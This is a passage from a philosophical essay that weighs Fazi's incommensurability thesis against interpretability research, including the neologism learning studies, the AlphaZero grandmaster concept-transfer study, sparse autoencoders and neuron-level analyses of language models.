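A more relevant piece of evidence in the essay is that some translation networks can translate between pairs of languages they were not explicitly trained on. The essay takes this to show that they have an internal language. Fazi could cite it as a representational reality inside the machine. Denson could point out that this internal language, if it is one, corresponds rather well to several human languages.

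In *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, Pavone and Plebe (2021), cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, say that they embrace Fazi's thesis. However, they call "incommensurable" a "problematic" term because it has several meanings. They also compare brains with deep networks, rather than human abstractions with those of machines, as Fazi does.

Some of their evidence is biological. Nervous systems evolved to conduct electricity with ions because living tissue cannot use metal wires. Mammalian brains contain hundreds of types of neuron, and a single neuron may have from about 500 inputs or fewer to more than 200,000. They also argue that artificial networks learn by a mathematical method that bears little resemblance to how the brain learns, and that attempts to make the method more like the brain's have reduced performance. On abstraction, the part closest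 to Fazi's argument, they offer no new evidence and repeat her example of the handwritten zero almost word for word, including the claim that a person could not have formed the network's representations. They also credit Jenna Burrell with a sentence on explainability that appears in Fazi's article.

Brains and networks do differ, but that does not show that they have no common measure. Pavone and Plebe themselves endorse a broad definition of computation that covers both. They also slide from "incommensurable" to "not comparable", which Kuhn and Fazi both carefully avoided. One of their comparisons counts against Fazi, because it shows that explanation is possible without shared experience. Bats navigate by sonar and sharks detect electricity, abilities that people lack and can hardly imagine having. Pavone and Plebe acknowledge that scientists can explain these abilities, even if the explanation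 is difficult for anyone without the training.

Their most original suggestion is that the development of deep learning resembles evolution. Designers choose the number of layers, the learning rate and similar settings largely by trial and error, and keep whatever works. Natural selection also keeps what works, whether or not the result is elegant or intelligible. A network would then be opaque for much the same reason that a brain is. The comparison may well be right, but it makes the network less of a special case than Fazi's argument requires.

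The second paper, *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026), comes from three researchers at Sony AI, who presented it at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It lists incommensurability among its keywords but draws mainly on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. Barad holds that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed do not exist as separate, fully determinate things before they come together. Morreale and colleagues infer that an explanation of an AI system emerges from the model, the tools, the people interpreting the results and the setting in which they do so, rather than lying inside the model to be uncovered.

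Morreale and colleagues sort explanation methods by whether researchers treat them as a lens, which gives a clear view of what is in the model, or as a mirror, which gives a partial or distorted one. They object that in both cases researchers assume the model already contains something a person could understand. For example, researchers had labelled a group of features "Michael Jordan", but some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones or to air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues suggest that better tools may not solve such problems if the cause is the fundamental difference between people and machines that Fazi calls incommensurability.

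Fazi's view is hard to reconcile with Barad's, because Fazi begins with two separate kinds of being, whereas Barad holds that their encounter produces the boundary between them. Morreale and colleagues also criticise the image of the black box for making obscurity seem natural, yet they describe AI as an "alien, possibly unexplainable system", which is close to the language Campolo and Crawford warn against.

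Still, Morreale and colleagues try to describe explanations that do not aim at translation, a task Fazi left undone. They imagine an interface for a program that generates music from text. It would offer several explanations of how the program works, some of them in conflict, for the user to explore and weigh, rather than a single correct account. This might suit a musician, who can try out an explanation and listen to the result, but someone refused a loan needs to know which of the conflicting explanations she can challenge.

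## What interpretability research shows about machine concepts

Fazi's claim that people could not have formed a network's features is partly empirical. However, her article does not discuss mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to find the features and computations inside a trained network and test their causal role, and interpretability researchers did not set out to test her argument. Their results bear on it only if one separates three questions: whether networks use features for which people have no word, whether people can learn those features, and whether some of them are impossible for people to learn even in principle.

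### Features without a word

Among computer scientists, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, come close to Fazi's position. They discuss a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. They would give the machine's concept a separate label, such as "sentiment_M", so that researchers don't assume it is the human concept of sentiment, since it probably differs in ways nobody has worked out. But they take it as a premise that people and machines have different concepts. Their main example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. They suppose that some general pattern lay behind the move, and say that nobody yet understands it.

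Their remedy is to invent words that people and models can both use. The researchers add a new word w to a language model, with its own vector E, and use it in ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a w answer". For each prompt, they supply one response that has the wanted quality and one that lacks it. They then train the model to be more likely to give the first kind of response, adjusting only E. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

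In two of their experiments, they taught human concepts, including variety, to Gemma, an open model from Google. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, and it had about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. Someone guessing at random would have a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Teaching Gemma a new word for variety made its guesses much more varied.

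In another experiment, researchers tried to give people a word for a machine's concept. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, "good_M", on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The effect was modest: requests for "extremely good_M" answers produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". People can use the word to refer to Gemma's concept before they understand it, but they still have to work out from the answers which qualities Gemma scores highly.

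In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of a meaning that people don't have. They trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", using the ordinary English word, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call this a machine-only synonym, but a person can learn this sense of "lack" in a minute, and the two models may share it because of something in their training rather than because they are machines.

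The same study shows why the lack of a good description is weak evidence that a concept cannot be expressed. One of the new words made Gemma use the English word "like" unusually often, a habit that anyone could describe in a sentence. But when the researchers replaced the new word with Gemma's own description of it, they got only about a third of the effect, because Gemma had described it badly.

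The philosopher Florian Boge argued in a 2024 paper that networks used in science may succeed because they develop internal stand-ins for concepts, and that these may track features of the data that researchers cannot see. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A network that relies on a similar cue will fail when the cue is missing, but Boge's worry is about a network that has found something real that its users do not understand. This supports Fazi's view of opacity without assuming anything about lived experience, but it leaves open whether the users could learn what the network has found.

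### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The closest test of that uses a self-taught game player, the kind of example Fazi herself uses. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given position. A network does not necessarily use a concept that researchers can read from it, but the result makes it hard to maintain that human and machine concepts have nothing in common.

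Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior ones, and solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

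Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in an inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping this sum small makes most entries zero. The method therefore looks for a simple direction that is consistently stronger in the play AlphaZero chose than in the play it rejected. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequalities, so the search needs some further condition to exclude it. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

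They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable and novel, and kept fewer than 2 per cent. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent dimensions, and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's dimensions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

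The novelty test measures what people have played rather than what they can think, since a grandmaster may understand a plan and avoid it as too risky. But it at least tests actual features.

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. Each grandmaster first worked through four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

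| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

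Schut and colleagues call their small study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than to recognise particular concepts. They compared teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero with training it on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They also selected concepts for teachability, so the study does not show whether people could learn the 97.6 per cent that failed that test.

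Still, the way the grandmasters learned matters to Fazi's argument. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that the verbal descriptions in their paper may not fully capture the concepts. If the players did acquire the concepts, they did so from examples, much as Kuhn learned what Aristotle meant by "motion". This supports Fazi's distinction between translation and interpretation, but it also counts against her premise about common experience, because AlphaZero has no experience of chess in her sense.

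Fazi could reply that the players and the program shared a board, rules and the aim of winning. That is a fair point, but it replaces a common form of life with a common task, which people can have with many machines. The researchers' guesses about why AlphaZero plays differently would support her better. People get tired, play against the clock and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position to finish safely. AlphaZero's training did not penalise slow wins. On this account, the conditions of human life do shape human chess concepts, but grandmasters can evidently still learn others.

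### Features in language models

In language models, researchers found early on that a single neuron, or hidden unit, often responded to several unrelated things. Many concluded that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to separate these features again. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

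x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction, each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the sum of the f values, so only a few are above zero for any given text. A researcher then reads the texts for which a particular f is highest and labels its direction based on them.

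In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this method already assumes a theory, namely that features are sparse and lie along straight directions. They also set out Jacqueline Harding's demanding standard for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it where the property is absent must make the model more likely to treat the input as having the property. A label should also be good enough that someone who has read only the label can predict which new texts will activate the feature.

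A plausible label on its own is weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and faulty statistics produced apparent responses to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher therefore has to show that a method finds something in a trained network that it does not find in an untrained one.

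Some researchers have recently returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

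Cammarata explains many of the odd cases by suggesting that the range of things a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". No language has a word for that category, and probably nobody would have thought of it, but it is easy to understand once someone has traced its history.

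Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automated description of the neuron, based only on what activated it, did not mention "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

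If these findings hold up, most parts of a language model do something that people can put into words. That would seriously challenge the claim that a network's features have no human counterpart, but it would not show that people can understand the whole model. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *AI Frontiers* that mechanistic interpretability had achieved little because AI models are complex systems, which nobody can expect to explain with a few simple mechanisms. The newer results on neurons do not answer this objection. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model needed only a small share of its neurons for each token. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then measured 23 open models and reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need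 a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation could consist entirely of intelligible parts and still be too long for anyone to follow.

The labels are also less useful in practice than they might seem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the related problem that a model may be used in situations not represented in the texts researchers based their descriptions on.

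A defender of Fazi could rightly say that these labels are only partial translations. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the word "Titanic" describes only the centre of the category. But Cammarata describes the edges in ordinary English too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want new words mainly because nobody can think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of a noun. They concede that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, though at tedious length.

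The defender's better reply is that language models are an easy case, since they learn from human writing and it would be surprising if they lacked human concepts. AlphaZero is a harder case, and the evidence that it has learnable concepts comes from 13 concepts that researchers had carefully selected. Image networks, which are closer to Fazi's digit reader, fall in between because they learn from pixels but usually with human labels. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of one image network, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. After researchers changed the network's design but kept its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. At least some of that network's opacity therefore came from its engineering rather than from a permanent difference between people and machines.

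### Whether any concept is beyond human learning

None of these studies could show that people can learn every machine concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it matters to a model's behaviour but people cannot understand it, whatever help they receive. They propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Under both forms, people may take as long as they need and use notes, tools and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the principle on Alan Turing's theory of computation, in which any universal machine can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

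Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on it, because researchers cannot explain a model if most of what drives it is alien. They also leave the "complexity class" undefined, so a defender of the principle could dismiss any counterexample by saying that it belongs to a different class.

Much of Fazi's argument is compatible with the principle, though the two sound opposed. She says that a network's abstractions have no human equivalent, while according to the principle, people can come to understand them. These claims could both be true if people can learn concepts for which they had no equivalent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi obscure this possibility by describing alien concepts as both "effectively untranslatable" and incomprehensible, two conditions that Kuhn carefully distinguished. Only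 Fazi's closing suggestion, that a human representation of these abstractions was never possible, clearly conflicts with the principle.

Failures to learn a concept also cannot easily show that humans are unable to learn it. One grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, even after studying the concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and that players may need more examples of it. Proving that nobody could ever learn a concept would take an argument about the limits of human thought, and it is not enough to point out that humans and machines lack common experience.

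Such an argument might come from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of understanding. They connect understanding with compression, since someone who understands a set of observations has a shorter description from which to reproduce or predict them. A network that performs well on new data must have found some regularity, so a shorter description should exist. But they grant that compressing a file does not necessarily make it easier to understand. A regularity might be compact enough for a network to use but too intricate for a person to hold in mind. In that case, some machine concepts would be out of reach because human memory and attention are limited, even if people and machines had a common measure.
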